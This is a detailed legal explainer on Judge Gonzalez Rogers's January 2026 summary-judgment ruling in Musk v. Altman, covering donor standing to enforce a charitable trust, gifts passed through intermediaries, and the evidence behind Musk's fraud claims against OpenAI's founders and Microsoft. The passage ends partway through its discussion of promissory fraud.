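# The January 2026 Summary-Judgment Ruling in Musk v. Altman

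## The lawsuit and what the judge had to decide

In *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in the federal court in Oakland, California, Elon Musk accused OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and two of its co-founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, of taking his donations for a nonprofit and then turning it into a business. On 15 January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to end the case before trial. She let all four claims then before her against OpenAI go forward, along with one of three against Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. WMOT (2026) reported that in May 2026 an advisory jury, whose verdict a judge may adopt or reject, unanimously decided that Musk had sued too late, and that Gonzalez Rogers agreed and threw out the case. The jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit structure, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

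The January ruling did not settle that question either. Gonzalez Rogers decided only that the evidence left something for a trial to resolve.

### From nonprofit to lawsuit

Musk, Altman, Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit corporation. They wanted "someone other than Google" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most intellectual work. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the full text of the January ruling, lists the commitments in the founding documents: the technology would benefit the public, OpenAI would seek to make it open source, and the corporation would not be organised for private gain. OpenAI (2025), in its motion for summary judgment, quoted more of the open-source clause, including the final words "when applicable", which leave room to argue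 about how firm the commitment was.

Musk and Altman became co-chairs, and Musk was one of the largest donors from the start. Gonzalez Rogers put Musk's donations at about $38 million, including $5 million a quarter from 2016 to 2017 and $12.7 million for office rent between September 2016 and September 2020. Because the money went through intermediaries, OpenAI later argued that Musk had no right to sue over it. Musk contends that the $38 million was roughly 60 per cent of OpenAI's early funding, according to Reuters' *Musk lawsuit over OpenAI for-profit conversion can head to trial* (2026). OpenAI's tax filings show about $133.2 million in contributions from 2016 to 2020, of which his share would be under 30 per cent.

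By 2017 the founders had begun to worry that AGI would need more capital than donations could supply. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever appeared to favour a for-profit affiliate, while Musk suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla. That autumn, Altman and Brockman told Musk by email that they still supported the nonprofit. Those emails and Brockman's private notes from the same months later became the centre of the fraud claim. Musk resigned from the board in February 2018 but agreed to keep donating and advising. He paid just under $10 million more, all of it for office space, and made his last payment on 14 September 2020.

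On 11 March 2019 OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a for-profit subsidiary that capped what investors could earn. It moved its employees there, along with "substantially all" of the intellectual property the nonprofit had developed. Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in July 2019, another $2 billion in March 2021 and a further $10 billion in January 2023. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose.

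Musk first sued in a California state court on 29 February 2024. He dropped that suit on 11 June, the day before a hearing on the defendants' request to dismiss it. On 5 August he sued again in federal court. The first claim in *Complaint* (Musk, 2024) was promissory fraud, which means making a promise with no intention of keeping it in order to get someone to rely on it. In November 2024 he expanded the complaint to 107 pages and 26 claims, adding his AI company xAI and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member, as plaintiffs and Microsoft as a defendant.

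### The summary-judgment test

OpenAI and Microsoft asked for summary judgment, a ruling that ends a claim before trial. Under the federal rules, they had to show that the law favoured them and that there was no genuine dispute of material fact, meaning no disagreement, backed by evidence on both sides, about a fact that could decide the claim.

Since Musk would carry the burden of proof at trial, the defendants could point to a gap in his evidence without having to disprove his case. Musk then had to fill the gap with specific facts. OpenAI reminded the court that judges have described this burden as "not a light one". But once Musk produced evidence on a point, Gonzalez Rogers had to view it in the light most favourable to him and draw every justified inference in his favour. If an email had two reasonable readings, she had to leave the choice between them for trial.

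The test therefore tilts any opinion denying summary judgment, including the January order, towards the party resisting it. Gonzalez Rogers described her account of the facts as undisputed unless she noted otherwise, but added in a footnote that the parties might disagree about what the facts meant or how to frame them. Nobody disputes that Brockman wrote his notes, for example, but she did not decide whether they show an intention to deceive Musk.

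### Why Musk lost in March 2025 and won in January 2026

Ten months earlier, the same judge had looked at some of the same emails and denied Musk a preliminary injunction, an order controlling the other side's conduct until trial. Musk had made four requests, including one to stop OpenAI from converting to a for-profit. To obtain the injunction, he had to show that he was likely to win, that he was likely to suffer irreparable harm before trial, that the balance of hardship favoured him and that an injunction would serve the public interest. Courts in the western United States will accept "serious questions" in place of likely success, but only where the hardships tip sharply towards the plaintiff.

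The conversion request depended on whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, meaning property given for a specific charitable purpose that the recipient is legally bound to follow. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) put the donations at more than $44 million. In it, Gonzalez Rogers noted that no contract or gift document with terms and conditions existed. Musk relied on emails and social media posts. In June 2015 Altman had described a plan for a nonprofit "for the good of the world", and Musk had answered "Agree on all." Musk also had the reassurances of 2017. OpenAI had evidence implying that Musk had considered turning the organisation into a for-profit himself. The judge found the emails "highly suggestive" but not enough, and called Musk's likelihood of success a "toss-up".

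That word determined the outcome of the request. If a trust existed, she wrote, preventing its breach would be in the public interest and the equities would favour Musk. She also agreed that using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion does irreparable harm, though she thought Musk's own claim of such harm looked weaker after he led a $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI's assets in February 2025. NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025) quoted Joseph Grundfest of Stanford, who took her to mean that "there might well be a charitable trust" but that she needed more evidence before imposing such an extreme remedy.

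A toss-up is not enough for a plaintiff who must show that he will probably win, or for a defendant who must show that there is nothing to try. This change of burden almost entirely explains why the two rulings differed on whether Musk had attached conditions to his gifts. The emails before the court in March 2025 would probably have been enough on their own to get that question past summary judgment. The January order does not show that the judge had come to think Musk was likely to win.

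The burden explains less about the rest of the ruling. The injunction request had not rested on fraud, and the judge had decided it on what she called a cursory record. By January 2026 the two sides had exchanged documents and questioned witnesses under oath, which brought out Brockman's notes. The burden also does not explain her decision that a donor in Musk's position had standing, the legal right to bring the claim. She treated standing mainly as a question of law and decided it in Musk's favour, as she had in a March 2025 footnote.

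### How 26 claims became seven

Gonzalez Rogers doubted that the full case could be ready for trial before 2027 or 2028. When she denied the injunction, she offered an early trial on the charitable-trust claim, and perhaps on the related contract claims, provided that everything else waited. Reuters' *Musk and OpenAI jury trial to begin in spring next year* (2025) reported that Musk and OpenAI had agreed to a fast track. On 4 April 2025 the judge split the claims into two phases. *Musk US battle against OpenAI, Microsoft moving quickly; antitrust claims stayed* (Miller, 2025) reported that she put the antitrust claims on hold. She set the first trial for 16 March 2026, but the date later moved to the end of April. Each side proposed a list of claims for phase one, and she adopted OpenAI's.

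In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, Gonzalez Rogers (2025) then dismissed the claim for breach of an express contract, since both sides agreed that no single document amounted to one and she did not accept that emails from 2015 to 2019 could together form one. She also dismissed racketeering and several other claims. She allowed the claim for breach of an implied-in-fact contract, a real agreement that a court infers from how people behaved, to proceed. She also kept the claim for unjust enrichment, which alleges that someone unfairly held on to a benefit at another's expense.

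A later order made Musk choose between implied-in-fact contract and unjust enrichment, and on 9 October 2025 he chose unjust enrichment. Lawyers describe both as implied contracts, but in an implied-in-fact contract the parties did agree, even if not explicitly, whereas in unjust enrichment the court imposes an obligation, as though there had been a contract, to stop the defendant from keeping what it should not have. Musk's choice left no contract claim for this trial, although his case had initially centred on an alleged founding agreement. OpenAI filed its motion for summary judgment eight days later and emphasised the retreat, saying that Musk had "jettisoned his lead contract claim entirely".

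The distinction between the two theories remained unclear. In the January order, Gonzalez Rogers still described the unjust-enrichment claim as resting on an alleged "implied agreement" that OpenAI had failed to honour. Musk's choice had a more definite effect on Microsoft, which he had accused of tortious interference, or deliberately causing OpenAI to break its contract with him. That accusation no longer had a basis once the contract claim was gone.

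### The hearing and the written order

Gonzalez Rogers heard argument on 7 January 2026 but stopped short of a formal ruling, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won't Shake Musk's Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026) noted, though much of the press coverage treated the matter as settled that day. "This case is going to trial," she told the lawyers during the 90-minute session, The Republic reported. She also said there was "plenty of evidence" suggesting that OpenAI's leaders had given assurances about keeping the nonprofit structure. She had yet to decide whether the unjust-enrichment claim against Microsoft would survive, but she hinted at the answer. *Musk claims against OpenAI over for-profit conversion going to trial* (Swift, 2026) quoted her as seeing no evidence that Microsoft had received a benefit from Musk.

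The written order, which is the ruling that counts, followed on 15 January. At the hearing Gonzalez Rogers had spoken of plenty of evidence, but in the order she used the more guarded language of the legal test and found "genuine disputes of material fact". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* quoted Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff as saying the ruling confirmed "substantial evidence that OpenAI's leadership made knowingly false assurances". The order does not go that far. Gonzalez Rogers wrote that Brockman's notes "could be read to suggest" an intention to deceive, which leaves open the possibility that they show no such intention.

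The table lists the seven claims the judge decided. The count numbers come from Musk's second amended complaint of May 2025; some claims have different numbers in earlier rulings.

| Defendants | Claim | What Musk alleged | Main arguments for ending it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Altman, Brockman | Unjust enrichment (Count IV) | They unfairly kept the benefit of his donations | Duplicates his other claims; he expected no payment; too late | Survives |
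| OpenAI, Altman, Brockman | Constructive fraud (VI) | They misled him in breach of a duty of trust, causing loss | No duty to him without a trust he can enforce | Survives |
| OpenAI, Altman, Brockman | Fraud (VII) | They promised to stay a nonprofit without meaning it | No false statement of fact; he did not rely on it; too late | Survives |
| OpenAI, Altman, Brockman | Breach of charitable trust (XVIII) | They turned his gifts away from their charitable purpose | No standing; no specific purpose attached to the gifts | Survives |
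| Microsoft | Unjust enrichment (IV) | It unfairly kept a benefit at his expense | Seeks the same relief as Count XIX | Judgment for Microsoft |
| Microsoft | Tortious interference with contract (V) | It caused OpenAI to break a contract with him | He had abandoned the contract claim | Judgment for Microsoft |
| Microsoft | Aiding and abetting breach of fiduciary duty (XIX) | It knowingly gave substantial help to OpenAI's breach of duty | It did not know of any breach | Survives |

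Musk's remaining claims under federal and California antitrust, unfair-competition and false-advertising law stayed in phase two, along with OpenAI's counterclaims. In April 2026, shortly before the trial opened, Gonzalez Rogers also divided phase one into a stage on liability and, if necessary, a stage on remedies, according to Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* (2026).

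## Whether a donor could sue to enforce a charitable purpose

Musk's charitable-trust claim was that OpenAI had to use his donations for a particular purpose and that he was entitled to enforce that purpose. Under California law, a charitable trust exists only if the settlor (the person who gives the property) shows an intention to create a trust, there is property for it to cover, and its purpose is charitable. OpenAI argued that Musk had no standing to sue and that he had given money to support OpenAI in general, which does not create a trust. In the January order in *Musk v. Altman*, Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the Northern District of California ruled for Musk on standing and left the purpose of his gifts to be decided at trial. The constructive-fraud claim depended on the same trust, so it survived summary judgment too.

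Property was the least difficult issue. A trust can hold cash, and the ruling concerns the roughly $38 million that Musk gave. He also counted his time, expertise and reputation as contributions, but OpenAI argued that a trust cannot hold skill or labour. He gave some Teslas too, which went as bonuses to the four employees he had picked.

### The attorney general and the "special interest"

A private trust has named beneficiaries who can sue if the trustee misuses the money. A charitable trust usually benefits the public, so the law made the state attorney general responsible for enforcing it. Traditionally, a donor who had completed a gift "had no standing" to enforce it, as the Connecticut Supreme Court put it in a 1997 case excerpted in CALI's casebook chapter *Supervision/Enforcement of Charitable Trusts*.

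The turning point in California was the state Supreme Court's decision in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (1964). Three trustees of an osteopathic college had sued the other 23 to stop them from turning it into a conventional medical school. The attorney general saw no harm to the public interest and argued that only he could sue. Justice Roger Traynor, writing for the majority, disagreed on both points. He reasoned that an attorney general might not hear of misconduct or might be too busy to pursue it, so a trustee or another person with a "sufficient special interest" could sue as well. He added that a charity must use its assets for the purposes for which it received them, even if another use would also benefit the public. On that reasoning, the decision of two attorneys general not to block OpenAI's restructuring could not by itself defeat Musk's claim.

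But the plaintiffs in *Holt* were trustees, not donors. Traynor did remark that donors who direct how a charity uses their gifts have an interest of their own, and Gonzalez Rogers relied on that remark while acknowledging that it was not necessary to the decision in *Holt*. OpenAI relied on an older California test that Traynor also quoted, under which only a trustee, a beneficiary or someone with a reversionary interest (a right to get the property back) may object to what happens to the property. Musk had disclaimed any reversionary interest.

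She cited the California Court of Appeal's *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), in which a donor had sued. In 2000 the L.B. foundation gave $1 million for a chair in cardiothoracic surgery at UCLA. A signed agreement set the qualifications for the post, required annual accounts and required the money to go to the University of California, San Francisco, if UCLA broke the terms. The foundation later sued, alleging that UCLA had given the chair to an unqualified person. UCLA replied that only the attorney general could bring such a case. The Court of Appeal let the suit proceed.

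Gonzalez Rogers presented the L.B. case as one in which a donor enforced a charitable trust, but the appeal court's main holding was that the agreement was a conditional contract and "not a charitable trust". The judges added that they "would have reversed" even if they had found a trust, because the attorney general's power does not exclude the donor "in this type of case". Gonzalez Rogers quoted the end of that sentence without its conditional opening. The passage still has some authority, because the court said at the outset that the donor had standing "in either event". But it is a weaker precedent than she suggested, and the L.B. foundation had a signed agreement of a kind that Musk lacked.

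OpenAI wrongly told the court that UCLA's breach in *L.B.* would have returned the money to the donor, as with an ordinary reversionary interest. Gonzalez Rogers pointed out that the money would have gone to another University of California medical school. She then wrote that Musk "retains a similar advisement interest", which is a stretch because the L.B. foundation had written its fallback into the agreement. OpenAI also cited two rulings, from 2016 and 2025, in which federal trial courts had read *L.B.* as not helping a donor without a reversionary interest, but she did not discuss them.

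One of those rulings quoted a line from *Patton v. Sherwood*, a 2007 California appeal, saying that a settlor cannot sue without keeping a reversionary interest, meaning a right to get the property back. Yet the settlor in that case won, according to LexPlug's summary of it. He had written into the trust his own right to object to the accounts and sue for breach, and the court found that this gave him a sufficient interest. So a California donor can sometimes sue without a reversionary interest. But Musk had no trust document, let alone one that reserved him a power to sue.

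### The Second and Third Restatements of Trusts

Much of the standing ruling depends on the Restatements, because the precedents left room for argument. The Restatements are summaries of judge-made law published by the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, judges and professors. They are not binding on their own, but courts often adopt them. The Second Restatement of Trusts, from 1959, allowed enforcement by the attorney general, a co-trustee or a person with a special interest, "but not by" the settlor, the person who creates the trust. The Third, in a section dated 2012, allowed the settlor to sue as well. Its commentary calls this "a departure" from traditional doctrine and justifies it by society's interest in honouring donors' reasonable expectations.

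Gonzalez Rogers concluded that California follows the newer rule. She reasoned that *Holt* had brought the Second Restatement into California law, and that California courts now consult the Third where it has replaced the Second. The state's Probate Code also adopts the common law of trusts, which changes as courts develop it. In her view, the Third Restatement settled any doubt that *L.B.* had left.

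OpenAI raised the serious objection that no California case had adopted settlor standing. A federal court applying state law must take that law as it stands and not predict changes. Gonzalez Rogers quoted *Autonomous Region of Narcotics Anonymous* (2022) to show that California uses the newer Third Restatement, but that case did not involve a suit by a settlor. According to the law firm Severson's summary, the court refused standing to a group that had not created the trust, and held that special-interest standing does not apply to a trust that its creator can still revoke. Another decision she quoted said only that courts "may look to" the Third Restatement for guidance. Her argument is also awkward because if *Holt* brought this section of the Second Restatement into California law, it presumably brought in the exclusion of settlors too. She quoted the exclusion in a footnote and replied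 that California courts had long let settlors sue when they kept a special interest.

She also replied that OpenAI had cited no case requiring California courts to adopt the Third Restatement provision by provision. That is fair, but she cited no California Supreme Court decision letting a donor sue simply as settlor. Her ruling is better understood as a reasonable forecast of how that court would rule. In *Turner v. Victoria*, a 2023 case about charity directors who risk losing their seats after they sue, the California Supreme Court repeated *Holt*'s point that enforcement by the attorney general alone is not enough. The law article *A Charitable Catch-22* describes *L.B.* as apparently "the beginning of a change in California law" towards donor standing. OpenAI quoted Iris Goodwin for the view that nearly all modern authorities deny donors standing unless they keep a right to the property,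 but Goodwin was writing in 2005, before the Third Restatement changed its position.

Gonzalez Rogers also reasoned that, even if being a settlor did not entitle Musk to sue, his special interest did. Part of this reasoning is circular, because the Third Restatement's commentary gives every settlor a special interest. She added that he had kept a right to advise. The commentary on such rights concerns a donor's power to advise the trustee, which on Musk's theory was OpenAI, but the documents she cited gave him a right to advise the funds that passed on his money. Her stronger point is that he had "some factual support" for having attached conditions to his gifts, but this makes his right to sue depend on facts she left for trial.

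### Donors with grievances, and donors who compete

Courts barred donors from suing partly to protect charities from harassing lawsuits. OpenAI emphasized this concern, calling Musk "a frustrated commercial competitor" trying to slow a rival. Besides seeking money in his federal lawsuit, Musk wanted OpenAI to open-source the research behind its GPT-4 model, which would also have helped his own company, xAI (Fortune, 2024). Brian Quinn, a corporate-law professor at Boston College, told Fortune of donors' attempts to recover or redirect money they gave to charities, "All those cases fail." *L.B.* is at least a partial counterexample, because the donor won the right to continue its suit.

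Gonzalez Rogers did not discuss Musk's position as a competitor. Under the Third Restatement it makes no difference, because a settlor has standing from having created the trust, regardless of motive or the size of the gift. She did address harassing suits, reading *Holt* as mainly concerned with claims by members of the general public, a much larger group than a charity's founding donors. That reasoning applies to the worry about many lawsuits, but not to the worry that a single donor with the means and commercial reasons to do so could tie up a charity in court for years. A judge can still deal with that by limiting what such a donor may win.

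The remedy matters because California courts have been wary of donors who sue for themselves. The California Court of Appeal (2014) refused to let "any disgruntled donor" claim personal damages from a charity's managers, though it gave no opinion on donations obtained through false promises, as Musk alleged his were. In January 2026 Musk asked for more than $100 billion of the nonprofit's alleged gains, payable to himself. In April he said the money should go to the charity instead. OpenAI (2026) argued in response that he was now suing on the nonprofit's behalf, and that Gonzalez Rogers had held in 2025 that he could not do so. The objection has procedural force, but a donor who enforces a charitable trust would normally ask for the property to go back to its charitable use. The L.B. foundation had asked for its money to move to another medical school.

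Other critics of Musk's case thought he needed a contract. Geeta Kohli Tewari of Delaware Law School told Fortune (2025), after the injunction ruling, that without one a donor cannot control a nonprofit's choice to convert. She compared Musk to a parent who cannot dictate a grown child's career. Her argument goes too far if it means that only a contract can bind a charity, since a trust can too, but it is a fair warning about proof. The Philanthropy Roundtable's *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy* notes that such disputes usually start from a written gift agreement, and that even donors who have one often lack standing. The group, which campaigns for donors' rights, is promoting a model bill that would let such donors sue.

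### The argument from Delaware law

Section 5142 of California's Corporations Code lists who may sue over a breach of charitable trust by a nonprofit: the corporation itself, its members acting in its name, its officers and directors, the attorney general, a person the attorney general has authorised, and anyone with a "reversionary, contractual, or property interest" in the assets. OpenAI, whose nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, argued that the section does not apply to corporations formed outside California. It cited the statute's definition of the corporations it covers and the internal-affairs doctrine, under which only one state should regulate how a company runs itself.

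Gonzalez Rogers responded in a footnote that the doctrine does not apply when another state has a more significant relationship to the parties and the transaction. OpenAI had gathered its charitable assets in California, was headquartered and mainly operated there, and had allegedly breached its duties there. She found that Musk had standing under the statute because of his "special interest and arguable quasi-contractual interest".

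The judge's answer on the doctrine is persuasive, but she did not address the statutory definition. The last step is also doubtful, because the statutory list does not mention a special interest and Musk had dropped his contract claim in favour of unjust enrichment. If the statute did not cover him, he could still rely on her ruling on common-law standing.

Musk also invoked a California law on charitable solicitations. OpenAI replied that only the attorney general could enforce the law and that it covers appeals to the public, whereas Musk had been a member of OpenAI until February 2018. Gonzalez Rogers did not decide this point in January, and it came up again during the trial. MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026) reported that both sides filed briefs on whether OpenAI and Altman had "solicited" Musk's gifts.

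### Money that passed through other hands

None of the $38 million went directly from Musk to OpenAI. At first OpenAI did not have its own tax-exempt status, so it told him to give through its fiscal sponsor, YC.org, an established charity that could accept tax-deductible gifts and grant the money to a newer project. YC.org assured Musk beforehand that it would be able to pass funds to OpenAI. Later he used donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor-advised fund is a charitable account whose sponsor legally owns the money while the donor recommends where it goes. The donor gets an immediate tax deduction only because the sponsor takes exclusive legal control, as Musk's agreements stated.

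OpenAI argued that this broke any legal link between Musk and the money, and that he therefore had no injury of his own, which Article III of the US Constitution requires of anyone suing in federal court. OpenAI also argued that if a trust did exist, its settlors were Vanguard, Fidelity and YC.org, because they owned the money when they gave it.

Its main authority was *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund* (2022), a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind Gonzalez Rogers. Philip Pinkert had put money in a donor-advised fund (DAF) at Schwab and sued over what he considered excessive fees. The judges held that he had no standing because he had kept only a right to give non-binding advice and did not allege that Schwab had ignored it. Christopher Woehrle, a professor of tax and estate planning, titled his 2022 commentary on the case *The Door to the Courthouse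 Finally Closed Shut for DAF Donors?*

The broad statement that a donor has no standing because he "gave up title to and control of his donation" comes from the Northern District of California's 2021 trial-level ruling in *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund*. Gonzalez Rogers cited the appeal court for it, but that court did not go that far. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler, who wrote the 2021 ruling, also said the result might differ if a fund had broken specific promises. Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of misleading him. Nobody had accused Schwab of using false statements to attract Pinkert's money, as Daniel Bress, one of the appeal judges, noted.

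Gonzalez Rogers distinguished *Pinkert* in several ways. In that case a donor sued his own fund over its fees, whereas Musk was suing the charity that received his money over how it used the gift. OpenAI argued that this weakened his case because he was a step further from the recipient, and that no court had ever let such a donor sue. But disputes over fees and over a charity's purpose involve different injuries, and *Pinkert* dealt only with fees.

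Her next point is weaker. She wrote that Musk was relying on the right he had kept to advise the funds, and that he had used it. But nobody could name a time when the funds or YC.org had failed to send his money to OpenAI as directed. If that was the right at stake, nobody had violated it, and Pinkert lost for much the same reason. Musk's alleged injury makes better sense as a broken condition on the gift.

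She also relied on Beeler's explanation that *L.B.* involved a restricted gift and Pinkert's case did not. But Beeler was applying California law, and said in the same passage that a donor must have a "definite interest in the property". The appeal court affirmed without addressing California law, so its decision gives the passage little support.

The hardest problem for Musk is explaining how his conditions still applied after the money passed through the funds. OpenAI's lawyers conceded at the hearing that he had given to the funds unconditionally and irrevocably, as the tax rules require, and they found no sign that the funds had attached conditions of their own. One possible reply is that OpenAI had already agreed terms with Musk and took the funds' money knowing that. Gonzalez Rogers did not spell this out. She held that giving through an intermediary does not deprive a donor of standing,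 especially where the donor recommended the gift and the sponsor carried it out, and warned that the opposite rule would leave many charitable trusts without effective enforcement. Her reasoning rests more on policy than on who owned the money. In a footnote, she named Musk as the settlor without explaining why the funds were not.

### General support or a specific purpose

A donor who has standing still needs a trust to enforce. Under the Third Restatement, an outright gift to a charity for its general purposes does not create a trust, but a gift for a specific purpose, "such as to support medical research", does. A hospital that accepts money for research must therefore spend it on research, though it may spend unrestricted gifts on nurses or a new roof.

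Musk testified in his deposition that he had attached two terms to his donations, that OpenAI would be open source and that it would remain a nonprofit. Other evidence gave him some support, including the founding documents and the founders' emails about them. In September 2017 he told his co-founders that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to staying a nonprofit. That is his clearest statement of a condition, but it could apply only to the money he gave afterwards, most of which was for office rent.

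OpenAI replied that these terms were its own mission. Every donor to a charity gives subject to its charter, and if that were enough, every donor would be a settlor with a right to sue. OpenAI's tax filings and audited accounts listed no restricted donations, and Musk had access to them and did not object. The charter's open-source clause was also loosely worded.

Gonzalez Rogers rejected the idea that a donor must add conditions beyond the charity's mission. She reasoned that a gift to a research hospital for research creates a trust even though the hospital already does research. She wrote that "the same is true" of Musk's alleged condition that a nonprofit, open-source organisation stay that way.

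The comparison is imperfect because a gift for research narrows what the hospital may do with the money, while Musk's terms describe the whole organisation. She also noted that the Restatement allows broad charitable purposes, but that rule helps decide whether a purpose is charitable, not whether a gift to an existing charity was restricted. A better argument for Musk is that a charity can amend its charter. In April 2020 OpenAI replaced the promise to seek to open-source its technology with a promise to seek to "distribute" it for the public benefit. A donor who had only supported the mission would have to accept that change, but a term attached to the gift would still bind the money. The term could therefore matter even if it matched the mission word for word when he gave.

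Whether Musk attached such terms depended on what he and OpenAI's leaders had said and meant. Gonzalez Rogers had called the existence of a trust a "toss-up" in March 2025. At summary judgment, because Musk's testimony and OpenAI's records supported opposite answers, she found a genuine dispute of material fact and left it for trial.

Musk acknowledged at trial on 30 April 2026 that no contract set the terms of his donation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026). He said he had relied on his understanding of the mission and on the corporate charter. "If you make a nonprofit, it's a nonprofit," he said. "What more do you need to know?" A trust does not require a contract, so the admission did not by itself defeat his claim. But his testimony helped OpenAI somewhat, because a donor who relies on the charter sounds much like one giving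 for general purposes. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy took up the point in her closing argument and disputed that his gifts had come with "specific strings attached", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

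## The evidence of assurances, the fraud claims and Microsoft

Musk's fraud claim covered about four months, from September 2017 to January 2018, when OpenAI's other founders told him that they wanted to keep the nonprofit. He alleged that Altman and Brockman were secretly planning a for-profit company at the time. Judge Gonzalez Rogers sent the claim to trial based on their emails and Brockman's private notes. Microsoft stayed in the case because of what its executives wrote about OpenAI between 2018 and 2022.

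### The talks of 2017

The founders spent that summer discussing a for-profit structure, and Musk took part willingly. On 13 July Brockman told Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison with OpenAI, that Musk thought a nonprofit had been the right choice early on but "may not be the right one now". OpenAI (2024), which published the message, also reported that Musk had his wealth manager register a public benefit corporation on 15 September as OpenAI's proposed new structure. The difficulty was control, as Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he expected this to change quickly. He told jurors in 2026 that he had meant his majority stake to shrink fast, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*.

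In the January order, which FindLaw reproduces, Gonzalez Rogers wrote that Musk insisted throughout these talks that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor". OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) quotes that phrase in context, from notes of a September call. Musk asked how to turn the nonprofit into something "essentially philanthropic" that was also a "B-corp or C-corp" (a public benefit corporation or an ordinary company). He added that the nonprofit should still exist "in some form". The fuller notes make it hard to argue that Musk opposed any for-profit arm.

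On the afternoon of 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman emailed Musk and Altman to say that the proposed structure could give Musk "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk answered nine minutes later that this was "the final straw". He said they could either do something on their own or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and that he would stop funding it until they had made "a firm commitment to stay". Altman replied the next morning, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

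Musk received two more assurances on 22 September. Zilis wrote to him that Brockman and Sutskever "would like to continue with the non-profit structure", and that evening she reported that Altman was "[g]reat with keeping non-profit". The order describes Brockman as assuring Musk "via email to" Zilis, but the text in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* is her summary of what he told her. People can mislead someone through a messenger, but a messenger's paraphrase is weaker evidence of what they promised than their own words would be.

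Zilis also wrote that Brockman and Sutskever knew they would have to guarantee not to "go off doing something else". So the commitment Musk wanted was at least partly a personal promise to stay at OpenAI and not leave to found a start-up. Brockman testified that Musk would resume his large donations only if the other founders agreed to stay for two years, not to recruit OpenAI's employees after leaving, and to give him two more board seats. They refused, Piedmont Exedra reported.

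### Brockman's notes and the assurances of January 2018

Before trial, OpenAI had to hand over a journal Brockman kept on his computer. In September 2017 he had written that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought that accepting Musk's terms would destroy the founders' "ability to choose" and "the economics".

The entries that mattered most to the fraud claim date from 6 November. After breakfast with Sutskever, Brockman recorded the conclusion that "we truly want the b-corp". He wrote "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", reasoning that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He wrote that they wanted Musk out, and predicted that Musk's "story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him". After a meeting with Musk, he added that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit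 from him" and "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert without him. Days later, under the heading "our plan", he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions". Meanwhile, he and Sutskever were telling Musk that they wanted to raise money for the nonprofit.

The day after the ruling, OpenAI published longer extracts and accused Musk of picking out fragments. Soon after the sentence about a lie, Brockman had written that the "statement must be, right now we have these concerns", and that the founders wanted to "see the fundraising landscape". According to OpenAI, he and Sutskever were still considering Musk's terms, and did not accept them because they thought it would be deceptive to do so and later create a for-profit without Musk's approval. If that is right, Brockman was working out how to avoid lying to Musk.

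That explanation is plausible for the sentence about a lie, but it fits less well with Brockman's prediction that Musk could "correctly" call them dishonest. Brockman was imagining a future fight over a conversion, so he may have been warning himself about something they had not yet done. He may also have been admitting that they were already hiding what they wanted. OpenAI maintains that they had told Musk and his staff they preferred a for-profit.

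At trial on 5 May 2026, Brockman described the journal as a "stream of thought" in which he tried to "puzzle things out" and sometimes contradicted himself. He denied promising Musk that OpenAI would never create a for-profit subsidiary. He also testified that he had never committed to keeping OpenAI a nonprofit, as Xu Yuan (2026) reported in *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo responded by questioning him about his stake in the for-profit, by then worth $30 billion.

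The last of the assurances came at the end of January 2018, after Musk told the founders that OpenAI was heading for "certain failure relative to Google". Brockman replied that OpenAI's "biggest tool is the moral high ground" and that to keep it they must "[t]ry our best to remain a non-profit". This was a promise to try. In the same email, Brockman gave Musk some warning of what might follow, telling him that potential backers had a "very large appetite for investments" and that Altman was working on a new fundraising structure.

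Musk's preferred solution was to merge OpenAI with Tesla. OpenAI says he first tried this in the autumn of 2017, after the for-profit talks had failed. The order quotes him as proposing that year that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", but the words come from an email that Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Tesla, wrote on 31 January 2018. Musk forwarded it the next day with the comment that Karpathy was "exactly right". When Musk endorsed this proposal for a commercial parent, he had already received nearly all the assurances he later sued over. He left the board three weeks later.

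### When a promise is a false statement of fact

A fraud claim in California requires a false representation, knowledge that it is false, intent to make someone rely on it, justified reliance, and a resulting loss. OpenAI argued that Musk could not show a false representation or reliance, and that he had sued too late. The judge also left the lateness defence for trial.

A person who makes a promise implies that they intend to keep it. The California Supreme Court held in *Lazar v. Superior Court* (1996) that a promise made without that intention misrepresents an existing fact, the speaker's state of mind. Breaking a promise that was sincere when made is not fraud. Musk therefore had to show what Altman and Brockman intended when they reassured him, not just that OpenAI later created a for-profit subsidiary.

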